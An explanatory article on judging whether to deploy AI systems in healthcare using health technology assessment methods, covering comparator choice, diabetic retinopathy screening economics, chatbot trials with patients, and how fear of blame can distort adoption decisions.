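# Judging whether to deploy an AI system with the methods of health technology assessment

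## What health technology assessment is and what it compares

Health technology assessment (HTA) is a structured judgment of whether a health technology is worth adopting compared with current practice. The technology may be a drug, device, test, operation or way of organising care. Public health systems use HTA to decide what to pay for. HTA dates from the 1970s, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, published its first HTA report in 1976.

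A company might offer a hospital software that reads MRI scans of the prostate and marks the areas that look like cancer. The hospital can buy it or continue to have a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) read each scan unaided. The company's figures show that the software finds most of the cancers in a set of test scans, but the hospital's radiologists find most cancers too. The hospital still needs to know how much better off its patients would be with the software than without it, and whether the difference is worth the money and the staff time.

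Hospitals often buy technology without first assessing its value. *Beyond CE Marking* (Ntais and Talias, 2026), a review of how health systems assess medical devices, lists clinical enthusiasm, procurement pressure and vendors' own initiatives among the usual reasons for adoption. It defines health technology assessment (HTA) as a multidisciplinary process that uses explicit methods to determine a technology's value at different points in its life cycle. The field's main associations agreed on this wording in 2020. Explicit methods are useful to a hospital because the assessor has to write down what the software competes with, what counts as a benefit and how good the evidence is, and other people can then dispute each entry.

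### Who carries out assessments

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out health technology assessments and writes guidance for the National Health Service (NHS). Its HealthTech programme assesses AI as well as diagnostics and medical devices (NICE, 2025). An assessment starts with about ten weeks of scoping, during which NICE decides what question to answer. Analysts then spend 12 to 30 weeks gathering evidence and, where they can, building an economic model, and a committee drafts the recommendation.

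Other countries split the work differently. The mandate of Canada's Drug Agency covers drugs, medical devices and clinical interventions. In Germany, the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) reports on the benefit of treatments and tests. IQWiG explains that a separate body, the Federal Joint Committee, decides whether the statutory health insurers will pay. Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), an independent committee established in 1998, compares the safety, effectiveness and cost of new services with what already exists. It advises the health minister but, according to MSAC's *What we do*, does not make funding decisions.

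In Germany, devices get much less of this scrutiny than drugs do. IQWiG assesses about 100 to 200 drugs a year and only 10 to 20 non-drug interventions, according to its *Assessment of non-drug interventions*. IQWiG's *What are non-drug interventions?* explains that German hospitals can introduce almost any new inpatient method and charge insurers for it without proving a benefit. Elsewhere, Ntais and Talias note, devices come in through departmental budgets, leases, donations and service contracts, often before any national body has examined them. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues, 2021), a review of the literature up to 2020, reported that a significant number of AI health tools, especially in the United States, had also gone through accelerated regulatory review without any HTA. A hospital considering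 an AI system may therefore find no national assessment to consult and may have to do the comparison itself.

### What a regulator's clearance leaves open

The software in the example will probably carry a CE mark, the European sign of regulatory conformity, or its British counterpart, UKCA. To grant one, the responsible body checks that a device is safe and performs as its maker claims for a stated purpose. The mark does not require evidence that the device beats the alternative, and Ntais and Talias distinguish regulation from HTA on this basis. Software that matches a competent radiologist can meet every regulatory requirement and still add cost without benefit at a hospital already staffed with competent radiologists.

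Canada gives regulation and HTA to separate organisations. Health Canada judges a drug's safety and efficacy, and the company can submit the drug to Canada's Drug Agency for HTA once that review is under way, according to *Around the World in HTAs*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation. In England, NICE normally expects a technology to have regulatory approval first, and it will not write guidance on a use outside the approved purpose.

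NICE has faced a real decision much like the hospital's. In March 2026 it published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI*, the scope of an assessment of seven products. All seven had a CE or UKCA mark for at least their main component, and three were already in use in the NHS, but NICE still had to find out whether any of them improved on a radiologist working alone. Its draft guidance in October proposed five for use while the NHS collects evidence for two years, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*.

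IQWiG's *What are the special challenges in the assessment of non-drug interventions?* points out that device makers have little reason to run strong studies because they can enter the market without them. Many device studies are too small or too short, and some have no control group of comparable patients who went without the device. An HTA body therefore asks for comparative evidence that the maker did not have to produce to enter the market.

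### The four-part question

Assessors define what they are comparing with a format called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparator and outcome. MSAC has a standing subcommittee dedicated to overseeing PICO documents. For the NICE assessment, Holmes, McCool and colleagues (2026) at the York Health Economics Consortium filled in the format in a protocol with the same title as the scope. The hospital could use their version almost unchanged.

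| Element | What assessors have to fix | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who the technology is for | People with suspected prostate cancer who are having a first MRI and have had no biopsy |
| Intervention | The technology and the way staff will use it | A radiologist reads the scan with the AI software and makes the final decision |
| Comparator | What would happen if the hospital did not adopt it | A radiologist reads the scan without AI |
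| Outcome | The results that matter to patients and to the service | Cancers found and missed, biopsies, time to diagnosis, survival, quality of life, costs |

The population leaves out men without symptoms who attend for screening, because cancer is much rarer among them and the same software would perform differently in practice. The intervention includes the radiologist as well as the software. Assessors use the term human–AI system for software judged together with the people, workflow and rules around it. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a report for NICE by its academic Decision Support Unit, recommends this system as the standard unit of assessment, since training, oversight and clinicians' reactions all affect the result. Holmes and colleagues exclude studies of software reading scans alone on the same logic,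 though they may readmit those studies if there is too little evidence on the combination.

The comparator is usual care, meaning current practice as staff actually deliver it, with its errors and delays. NHS radiologists usually read prostate scans in the order they were taken, so the most worrying scans get no priority. NICE reports that between October 2021 and June 2024, only 29% of urological referrals that ended in a cancer diagnosis received it within the 28-day target. Software that sorted the queue might help even if it never spotted a cancer that a radiologist would have missed. An assessor who compared the software with prompt, expert reading would miss that benefit.

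NICE chooses outcomes that matter for the decision, whether or not anyone has measured them. The prostate protocol includes survival and quality of life as well as reading time and accuracy, which are much easier to collect. It also includes the number of clinically insignificant cancers that the software finds. Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them can lead to biopsies and treatment with lasting complications, so a higher number may be worse.

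### Measuring the difference

Every entry in the table is used for the same comparison, between what happens with the software and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), in one case or across a whole service. Suppose the software flags 40 suspicious scans in a month, and the radiologists would have flagged 36 of them unaided. The software has then changed the reading of four scans, though a sales presentation might credit it with all 40.

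Nobody can observe the counterfactual for an individual patient, who goes through the hospital once. A randomised trial estimates it for a group by letting chance decide who gets what. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 500 men to each way of reading. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If 75 men in the usual-care group have a biopsy that finds no cancer, and only 60 in the AI group do, the best estimate is that the software spares 3 men in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy. That estimate is uncertain, because with groups of this size chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six.

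Most studies of AI readers instead report accuracy, using two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If 30 of 100 men have cancer, a test with 90% sensitivity flags 27 of them and misses three. If its specificity is 80%, it clears 56 of the 70 healthy men and wrongly flags the other 14. Among 100 men without symptoms, perhaps two have cancer, and the same test would flag about 20 healthy men to find those two, which is why the population entry in the table matters so much.

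Both numbers depend on knowing who has cancer. In the prostate assessment, NICE determines this from further investigations, mainly biopsy. Men with a low scan score can decline a biopsy, and if they have cancer, it may go undetected for years. Studies can therefore overestimate sensitivity.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a patient gains, so assessors use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer life at lower quality, such as two extra years at half of full health. Because QALYs put longer life and avoided complications on the same scale, a committee can compare an AI reader with a new drug or an extra nurse. QALYs capture some benefits poorly, such as the relief of getting an answer sooner. NICE asks analysts to describe these separately and, where possible, to estimate their size.

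### Why assessors treat AI as a test

Most medical AI produces information, such as a mark on a scan, a risk score or a draft report, which cannot cure anyone by itself. IQWiG gives the example of a laboratory test for heart attack, which helps the patient only if doctors can then treat the heart attack and the treatment leads to a better result. The prostate software starts a similar chain. It marks an area on the scan, and the radiologist looks at the mark and scores the scan from 1 to 5. Doctors should offer a biopsy to anyone who scores 3 or more. The biopsy result helps to determine whether the patient has surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring, and that choice affects how long and how well he lives. If the radiologist would have given the same score without the mark, the mark changes nothing later in the chain, however accurate it is. For years, HTA bodies have assessed blood tests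 and scanners by following this kind of chain, and they have extended the approach to AI.

AI software does not always resemble a test. Some is useful because it saves staff time, and some treats a condition directly. Hill and colleagues discuss "copilots" inside electronic patient records, which retrieve information, draft notes and, if the hospital allows it, trigger actions. Once software acts without a clinician's approval, it starts to resemble a treatment more than a test, and an assessor has to look for harms that can occur without an intervening human decision.

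### The order of an assessment, and how far it has travelled

When an AI system is assessed as a test, the assessment follows a set order. Assessors first describe the comparator in detail. They then measure how much the software's output changes clinicians' decisions and link those changes to health outcomes, either through one study that follows patients from scan to outcome or through a model that combines separate studies. Next, they divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs to find the cost per QALY gained, and they grade how certain the estimates are. Decision-makers then adopt the technology, reject it, or allow it for a limited period while evidence accumulates. They revisit the decision later because both the software and usual care will have changed.

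This sequence is routine for drugs and familiar for diagnostic tests. Applying it to AI deployment in general is a proposal with some precedents. Hill and colleagues make the boldest attempt, extending HTA to what they call frontier AI, meaning systems whose effects depend on how an organisation configures them and which keep changing after installation. They think NICE could adopt some of their twelve recommendations quickly, including a stricter justification of the comparator, but they class others, such as plans for tracking every update, as long-term aims. NICE funded the report but is not bound by its recommendations.

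A second precedent is closer to ordinary office work. *Care and consideration* (2026), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote in partnership with NICE, examines how NICE could adopt, evaluate and govern AI tools for its internal processes. The institute found that public bodies have little regulation or guidance for many such uses.

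## Choosing what the AI system is compared with

All later results in an assessment are differences from the comparator, so choosing the wrong comparator makes them wrong too, however careful the arithmetic. The assessor needs to establish what the health service would do without the AI system and where in that existing care the system would be used.

### How NICE sets the comparator

NICE chooses the comparator during scoping, after asking clinicians, patients and companies how care works now. The comparator can be established NHS practice or care that existing guidance recommends. Where the NHS does nothing, the comparator is "no activity". A technology that has become established practice can be the comparator even if it lacks regulatory approval for the patients in question. If the new technology is meant to fix faults in current care, such as delays, uneven access and variation between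 hospitals, assessors also have to describe those faults.

The comparator normally excludes the product under assessment, even if some hospitals already use it, as some did in the prostate assessment. But once a type of product becomes established practice, no separate comparator remains. NICE can then use its "existing use" route, which compares similar products with one another to guide purchasing. This helps a hospital choose between AI readers, but it comes too late to establish whether the hospital needed one.

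### Replacement, triage or add-on

One of the three roles a new test can take in existing care is to replace the current test. The assessor then compares a service in which software reads everything with one in which people do.

A triage test comes before the current test and determines who goes on to it. The software clears the images that look normal, and people read only the rest. Nobody looks at the cleared images again, so the assessor has to count the cases that the software wrongly clears and weigh them against the reading time saved.

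An add-on works alongside the current test or after it, as in the prostate assessment, where a radiologist still reads every scan. Staff keep most of their workload, so the software is usually worth its cost only if it finds disease they would have missed, and the assessor also has to count the extra false alarms. The same product can have different roles in different countries. Software that reads mammograms can replace one of the two radiologists where two read each image, but is an add-on where only one does.

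Screening for diabetic eye disease shows how much the AI system's role matters. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people often notice nothing until they start to lose their sight. Screening programmes photograph the retina, a trained person grades the photographs, and anyone with signs of serious disease goes to a specialist. Software can grade the photographs instead.

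Xie and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, modelled three ways of running Singapore's screening service. AI triage was the cheapest at $62 per patient per year, compared with $66 for replacing human graders with AI and $77 for human grading. These figures come from *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, in which Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) review 18 economic studies.

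Replacement cost more than triage even though it used no human graders, probably because of false alarms. The researchers gave all three arrangements the same sensitivity, 89.9%. Specificity was 81.8% for software alone, 99.2% for human graders, and 99.6% for software with people checking what it flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients need a specialist. Each arrangement finds 90 of them. Software alone also refers 164 people who don't need a specialist, compared with seven for human graders and four for triage. Under triage, people look at about 254 patients' photographs instead of 1,000. An assessor who had considered the software only as a replacement for human graders would have found a saving but missed the larger saving from triage.

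### Compared with trained graders

England's diabetic eye screening programme is one of the strongest comparators for an AI grader. It examined 2.2 million people in 2017–18, nearly 83% of those invited, and up to three trained graders read each set of photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. By 2009–10, diabetic eye disease was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades. Adding AI software to such a service can save labour but can prevent little further blindness.

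Shanghai also had a working service, in which 250 community health centres took the photographs and retinal specialists graded them remotely. From 2020, 56 of the centres switched to grading by software. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*, used the programme's costs to model 30 years of annual screening from the age of 65. Compared with the specialists, the software saved $83 per person and lost 0.005 QALYs, or about two days in full health. That is a saving of roughly $15,200 for each QALY lost. The researchers would accept such a loss only if the saving per QALY was at least the city's economic output per person, so they judged the software not cost-effective.

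Replacing specialists with software saved little on screening, which cost $10.10 per person with human grading and $9.60 with software. Over 30 years, a difference of 50 cents a year cannot come to more than $15, so most of the $83 saving must come from later in the pathway, probably because the software missed some people who would otherwise have gone on to expensive treatment. An assessor should treat this as patients going without care, even if a hospital manager would count it as a saving.

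The researchers also assumed that the specialists never made a mistake, while the software caught 80.5% of sight-threatening disease. They varied the graders' accuracy in a further analysis, but the starting assumption favours the humans. In practice, graders' accuracy varies widely. Leigh and colleagues list a Thai study in which human graders had a sensitivity of 73.7% and the software 95%. In an Australian study, general practitioners caught 43.3% of all diabetic eye disease, ophthalmologists 84.8% and the software 87%. "Human grading" is therefore too vague a comparator, and an assessor has to specify who does it, with what training and at what wage.

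Thirteen of the 18 studies in the review favoured AI, three were neutral and two, including the Shanghai study, were unfavourable. Leigh and colleagues attribute much of the favourable result in rich countries to the high cost of human graders there. About a third of the studies reported financial ties to AI companies, which is another reason to be careful with the tally.

The newest American model, *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026), adds a third option by comparing AI with both an examination by an eye care professional and remote reading of photographs by people. With AI, three times as many patients completed screening as with the examination, and about eight times as many started treatment. But in a small primary care network willing to spend $400 per patient over five years, remote reading by people was the better choice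 at sites screening up to 2,282 patients, and AI was better above that number. At $1,500 per patient, AI became the better choice from 885 patients. In a large health system willing to spend only $800 per patient, the ordinary examination was the best choice at every volume tested. Leaving out remote reading would have overstated the case for AI at the smaller sites.

### Compared with no screening

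The Shanghai accuracy figures lead to very different results in a place without graders. Among 1,000 people with diabetes, 50 of whom have sight-threatening disease, specialists who never err would flag all 50 and the software would flag 40. Only about half of the people referred in Shanghai went to the hospital, and at that rate 25 patients would get there after human grading and 20 after AI grading. The software would therefore get five fewer people treated than the specialists would, at least until the next annual round, but 20 more than no screening would.

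Rural China is close to that second situation. In its central and western regions, medical institutions below county level have at most 0.05 ophthalmologists per 10,000 people. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in rural China* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) modelled screening around the city of Changzhi with EyeWisdom, which Leigh and colleagues also list as the software in the Shanghai study. Screening cost about $5,200 more per person than no screening and gained 0.33 QALYs, or about $15,600 per QALY. Li, Li and colleagues judged it cost-effective because their limit was about $30,200 per QALY, three times China's economic output per person.

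Both ratios are around $15,000 per QALY, but they lead to opposite conclusions. In Changzhi the health system pays that amount for each QALY gained, while in Shanghai it saves that amount for each QALY lost. The studies also differ in more than the comparator. Li and colleagues assumed that every patient attends screening, follow-up and treatment, which was far from true in Shanghai. They also set the cost of blindness at zero, which makes screening look less cost-effective.

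One result of their model is hard to believe. It puts ophthalmologists 0.31 QALYs behind the software and only about 0.02 QALYs ahead of no screening. Yet Leigh and colleagues list the ophthalmologists' sensitivity in that study as 96%, against 90.8% for the software. Ophthalmologists who find more disease, in patients who always turn up for treatment, should not lose nearly all of the benefit. The comparison with no screening may be sound, but the comparison with ophthalmologists needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

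*Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares the same three options in one model, with more plausible differences between them. The table gives the results from the health system's point of view. The $1,800 figure is calculated from the paper's other numbers.

| Option | Cost per person | QALYs per person | Cost per QALY compared with no screening |
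|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | $0 | 16.59 | – |
| AI screening | $180 | 16.76 | $1,108 |
| Screening by ophthalmologists | $215 | 16.71 | about $1,800 |

AI screening is the best of the three options here because it costs less than screening by ophthalmologists and is slightly more effective. But screening by ophthalmologists is also excellent value compared with no screening, as any competent screening would be, because untreated disease does so much harm. An assessor who compared AI only with no screening would learn that screening works, which health services have long known, but little about whether the screening needs AI.

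A "no screening" comparator also needs a proper description. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Punjab in which 200 people received standard care without screening. Staff still counselled them and referred them all to the district hospital for an eye review. Some will have gone and had disease diagnosed there. The researchers have so far reported whom the screening reached and how staff delivered it, but not its effect on health.

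### Comparators that mislead

Hill and colleagues find that evaluations of frontier AI often use comparators that do not match the decision the NHS has to make. Some compare an algorithm with other algorithms instead of with standard care. Others use retrospective datasets (stored records or images), which do not reflect the point in the care pathway where someone has to decide. Others come from services abroad that are organised differently from the NHS. In each case, the study may report strong performance but leave readers unsure what the AI is better than.

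The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a careful study with the first two features, which tested four commercial systems on the same 2,068 stored photographs from Tanzania. Sensitivity ranged from 83.9% to 93.7% and specificity from 70.3% to 79.0%, and the most sensitive system was the least specific. A programme that has already decided to buy AI needs this information. The study cannot help a programme decide whether to buy AI, because it treated the answers of English graders as correct, so the software could not score better than the human graders.

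Tests on stored images can also overstate how well software would perform in a clinic. When the researchers removed the photographs that human graders had found unreadable, the sensitivity of the four systems rose to between 91.2% and 96.6%. A clinic has to photograph those patients again or send them to a specialist, and the comparison should include the cost of doing so.

Comparing an AI system with a service model from elsewhere can mislead, even within the United Kingdom. Leigh and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Prescott and colleagues of software for detecting swelling at the centre of the retina. The software cost about $147 a year, less than manual grading as done in England ($153) but more than as done in Scotland ($140). A study from Singapore or Iowa could mislead an NHS hospital by much more.

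To prevent these errors, Hill and colleagues want NICE to state during scoping exactly which two things it is comparing, such as standard care and AI-supported care, AI-supported care and an existing digital tool, or a redesigned service and the current one. When a randomised trial is not possible, they want assessors to describe the assumed counterfactual and explain how they estimated it. They also ask for intermediate effects, such as faster throughput, to be linked to patient outcomes and costs.

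### When staff already use a chatbot

Comparators are harder to define for general-purpose tools because staff can adopt them without asking anyone. Hill and colleagues cite Canada's Drug Agency, which observed that clinicians sometimes already use widely available AI tools without their employer's approval, training or rules. By the time a hospital or national body considers an official tool, usual care may therefore already include AI, in different amounts on different wards. Hill and colleagues argue that the practical choice for many services is between leaving AI use to each person's discretion and bringing it under formal approval and oversight.

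The choice of comparator can reverse the result. For example, a hospital might have 100 doctors, 40 of whom already use a public chatbot to draft ten letters a day each. One draft in 50 contains a serious mistake that the doctor fails to notice, so there are eight such mistakes a day in 400 letters. The hospital is considering an approved tool for all 100 doctors, with training and spot checks, which would bring the rate down to one letter in 200. If each doctor used it for ten letters a day, there would be five mistakes a day in 1,000 letters. The approved tool would therefore add five mistakes a day compared with a hospital without chatbots, but remove three compared with the hospital as it is.

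The benefit also shrinks. If the public chatbot saves each of its 40 users 20 minutes a day, and the approved tool would save each of the 100 doctors 25, the gain is 2,500 minutes a day compared with no chatbots but only 1,700 compared with current practice. A business case that assumed nobody was already using a chatbot would overstate the time saved by almost half.

Doctors' use of their own chatbots can also distort a trial. Suppose researchers randomly give half of the doctors the approved tool, and some of the other half keep using their own chatbots. The trial then measures the effect of managed use compared with unmanaged use. The hospital may want that comparison, but anyone who reads the result as the effect of AI compared with no AI could wrongly conclude that AI does very little. Trial designers call this contamination. They can limit the problem by asking the control group what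 they use, or by checking network logs, before and during the trial.

NICE's practice of leaving the assessed product out of the comparator fits this situation badly. Applied strictly, it would require the assessor to imagine a hospital without chatbots, which may no longer exist. "No chatbots" is a realistic option only if the hospital can enforce a ban, and the assessment should then include the cost of enforcement. Even a successful ban might not restore the earlier level of care if doctors had lost some skill while using chatbots. The assessor should report comparisons with both current chatbot use and no chatbots, and state which one matches the choice the hospital faces.

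Hill and colleagues suggest that NICE's guidance set minimum conditions for introducing a tool, including a list of approved uses, training, a route for escalating problems, and local audit, but they do not want NICE to police unapproved use. The conditions distinguish managed from unmanaged use, so they are part of the intervention, and the assessor has to include their cost.

### Usual care, the best alternative, or the same money spent otherwise

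NICE's approach starts from usual care as staff deliver it. There is a strong argument for this, because patients will get that care, faults included, if the hospital turns the AI system down. American patients often fail to see a specialist after a referral. In one study of low-income patients that Leigh and colleagues include, the researchers put attendance at 11.5% after ordinary screening and 54.9% after AI screening, which gives the result at once. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, also found that among 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, more at-risk patients reached eye care after an AI result than after an ordinary referral. An assessor who assumed that every referred patient attends would miss this benefit. In the Shanghai model, a 7.5% rise in attendance after AI grading was enough to put the software ahead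 of the specialists.

The worse usual care is, the better any new product looks when compared with it. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports that AI screening cost about 52% less per diagnosed case than referral by a physician, largely because patients and their carers spent less. Much of that saving probably comes from doing the test in the primary care clinic. If the clinic took the same photograph and sent it to a human grader, patients without disease would avoid the same journey. Comparing AI screening with usual care doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of taking the photograph in the clinic.

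The Punjab trial also compared groups that differed in more than the use of AI. Staff screened one group at a health centre, where people graded the photographs, and another at home, with a smartphone camera and AI. In the first group 40% of eligible people declined, compared with 13% in the second. This difference is weak evidence about AI, since distance was the most common reason for declining the health centre. To find out what the software added, the researchers would have needed another group whose photographs were taken at home and graded by people.

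For this reason, some comparisons should include the best non-AI care the service could provide. There is good evidence from India that such care can be worthwhile. *Costs and cost-effectiveness of the Kerala pilot screening programme for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the programme screened over 5,300 people in 2019 at a cost of about 22,000 rupees per QALY, including treatment. *Optimising diabetic retinopathy screening at primary health centres in India* (2025) compared several annual screening strategies with standard care, which includes no screening, and found that all of them cost less. The best was tele-supported screening of people who had had diabetes for at least five years, which could cut new cases of blindness by 38.5% nationally. An AI screening product for India therefore has to do better than this strategy as well as better than no screening.

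The objection is that the best alternative may not be available in practice. Rural China is short of ophthalmologists, so if an assessor rejects AI there because specialists would do better, patients may end up with neither. The Regional Technical Resource Centre for Health Technology Assessment, in *Available technologies for detection of diabetic retinopathy from colour fundus photographs*, recommended tele-screening for states with strong primary care, like Kerala, and warned that district hospitals need the capacity to treat the patients it finds. A non-AI alternative should likewise be included in the comparison only if somebody can staff it, pay for it and run it. If somebody can, leaving it out is hard to defend. NICE's rules already allow its inclusion when existing guidance recommends it, even if few hospitals have adopted it.

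A hospital can also compare the AI system with other uses of the money. In Shanghai, only half of the people referred went to the hospital. Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, raising attendance from 50% to 60% under specialist grading would bring five more patients to treatment, the same number that switching to software would lose. Telephone reminders or a transport voucher might achieve that. The hospital could also spend the licence fee on another grader, who could do other work when the queue is short.

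This comparison can never be completed, though, because there is always another use for the money and good evidence exists for only a few of them. Budgets also come with restrictions, and an equipment fund may not be able to pay a salary. National HTA bodies instead use the threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY, to represent everything else the money could do. A local manager choosing between filling one vacancy and buying one software product should compare the two directly.

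## How the AI system changes the decisions people make

After choosing the comparator, the assessor has to find out which decisions the AI system changes and whether those changes are improvements. This requires testing people and the AI system together, with the model's own score as only one input.

Two hospitals might use the same copilot for clinical notes, but one might require a clinician to sign every draft while the other lets the software act unless somebody overrides it. A test of the drafts alone would give both hospitals the same result, although mistakes would reach patients more easily in the second. Hill and colleagues also want claims of time saved to account for the time staff spend checking the output. They add that HTA bodies already judge screening as a whole service, because a good test achieves little if staff misread the results or the clinic can't provide follow-up.

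### A chatbot alone and in people's hands

A model can score well by itself and still fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's.

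The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these people on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases.

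Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find out where information was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, because they no longer received the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Users chose among them little better than chance, since only 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

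Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it found different scenarios easy than real people did.

The study has limits. Its participants were reading about an illness rather than suffering from one, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models would probably score higher alone and may be better at getting users to mention missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether these gains would help users. An assessor should therefore repeat the experiment with a current model instead of reusing the percentages.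 The control group is worth copying, though, because the chatbots would have looked very helpful compared with random guessing, which would pick the right level of care 20% of the time.

A system's effect on decisions also depends on who uses it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with an LLM gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Medical students probably know which details of a case matter and can recognise a good answer, so an assessor should not assume that a result from one group of users applies to another.

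### The counterfactual outcomes matrix

Both of those trials compare success rates between groups, so they do not show how often the AI system turned a wrong decision into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. The usual two-by-two table of test accuracy has the same gap, since it sorts cases only by whether the person has the disease and whether the test flagged it. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, Lehner and Yeo (2025) split each of the table's four cells in two according to what the clinician would have decided without the AI. They call the result a counterfactual outcomes matrix.

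Their running example is a clinician using AI to look for cancer in medical images. The table gives invented figures per 1,000 cases.

| | Flagged with or without AI | Flagged only with AI | Cleared only with AI | Cleared with or without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 800 people without cancer | 90 | 70 | 90 | 550 |

With the AI, the clinician finds 25 cancers she would otherwise have missed, but misses 10 she would otherwise have found. She also avoids 90 false alarms and raises 70 new ones. Her sensitivity rises from 72.5% (145 of 200 cancers found) to 80% (160 of 200), and her specificity from 77.5% (620 of 800 people without cancer correctly cleared) to 80% (640 of 800).

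The AI changes 195 decisions, improving 115 and making 80 worse. An ordinary accuracy study would report only the net effect of 15 more cancers found and 20 fewer false alarms.

The net figures may be enough for a committee interested in average health if the extra cancers detected are similar to those missed. But if the 25 extra cancers are mostly slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, and the 10 missed ones are aggressive, patients could end up worse off despite the higher sensitivity. An assessor can check this only by examining the two groups separately.

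### When the AI's errors cost more than its successes earn

Lehner and Yeo next ask whether the person who decides to deploy the AI would gain from it. They give each outcome a score, called its utility: 2 for a cancer found, −10 for a cancer missed, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for a healthy person correctly cleared. Weighting each score by how often its outcome occurs gives an expected utility per case of 0.18 without the AI and 0.40 with it, so on outcomes alone the AI more than doubles the benefit.

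Lehner and Yeo then add the consequences of people finding out that the AI changed a decision. When a hospital misses a cancer, it routinely reviews the case, and the reviewers may conclude that the clinician would have caught it if she had not deferred to the software. Nobody reviews a correct diagnosis to find out whether the software led to it. Lehner and Yeo express this difference with a second set of invented numbers.

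| Decision changed by the AI | Cases per 1,000 | Chance that anyone notices | Points if noticed | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 25 | 1% | 5 | 1.25 |
| Cancer missed | 10 | 80% | −30 | −240 |
| New false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −14 |
| False alarm avoided | 90 | 1% | 5 | 4.5 |

The total is about −248 points, nearly all from eight missed cancers that are later discovered. This lowers the score with AI from 400 to about 152, or 0.15 per case, below the 0.18 without AI. A clinic that bears the blame would do better to reject the AI, even though its patients would do better with it.

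The numbers show that such a conflict is possible, but not how common it is. A small change in the penalty for a discovered miss would also reverse the result. At 26 points instead of 30, the clinic would do slightly better with the AI. The outcome scores reflect the clinic's interests as well as the patient's. A missed cancer, for example, scores −10 partly because it can lead to a malpractice claim. An assessor would replace these scores with estimates of health gained and lost.

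Radiologists worry about blame. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a review of stress in the profession, over 52% of the breast imaging specialists surveyed in one study named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% expected the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

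The idea that people blame doctors for following AI has less support. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American experiments and reports that lay jurors are more likely to hold a physician liable for rejecting AI advice. If that holds for scans, the 30-point penalty is too high. But the clinic would face a different risk, because clinicians may have dismissed the software's marks on some of the 30 cancers missed with or without AI. Some hospitals permanently keep those marks, so a lawyer could find them.

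### Whether an assessor should count blame

HTA frameworks have historically put patient outcomes first, according to *Evaluation framework for health professionals' digital health and AI technologies* (van Kessel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by the diagnostics company Roche. On that view, blame should not count in the assessment. If a national committee subtracted the clinic's embarrassment from the patients' gain, unfair reviews of an AI system's mistakes could lead it to reject a system that finds more cancers. It would be fairer to change how hospitals review mistakes.

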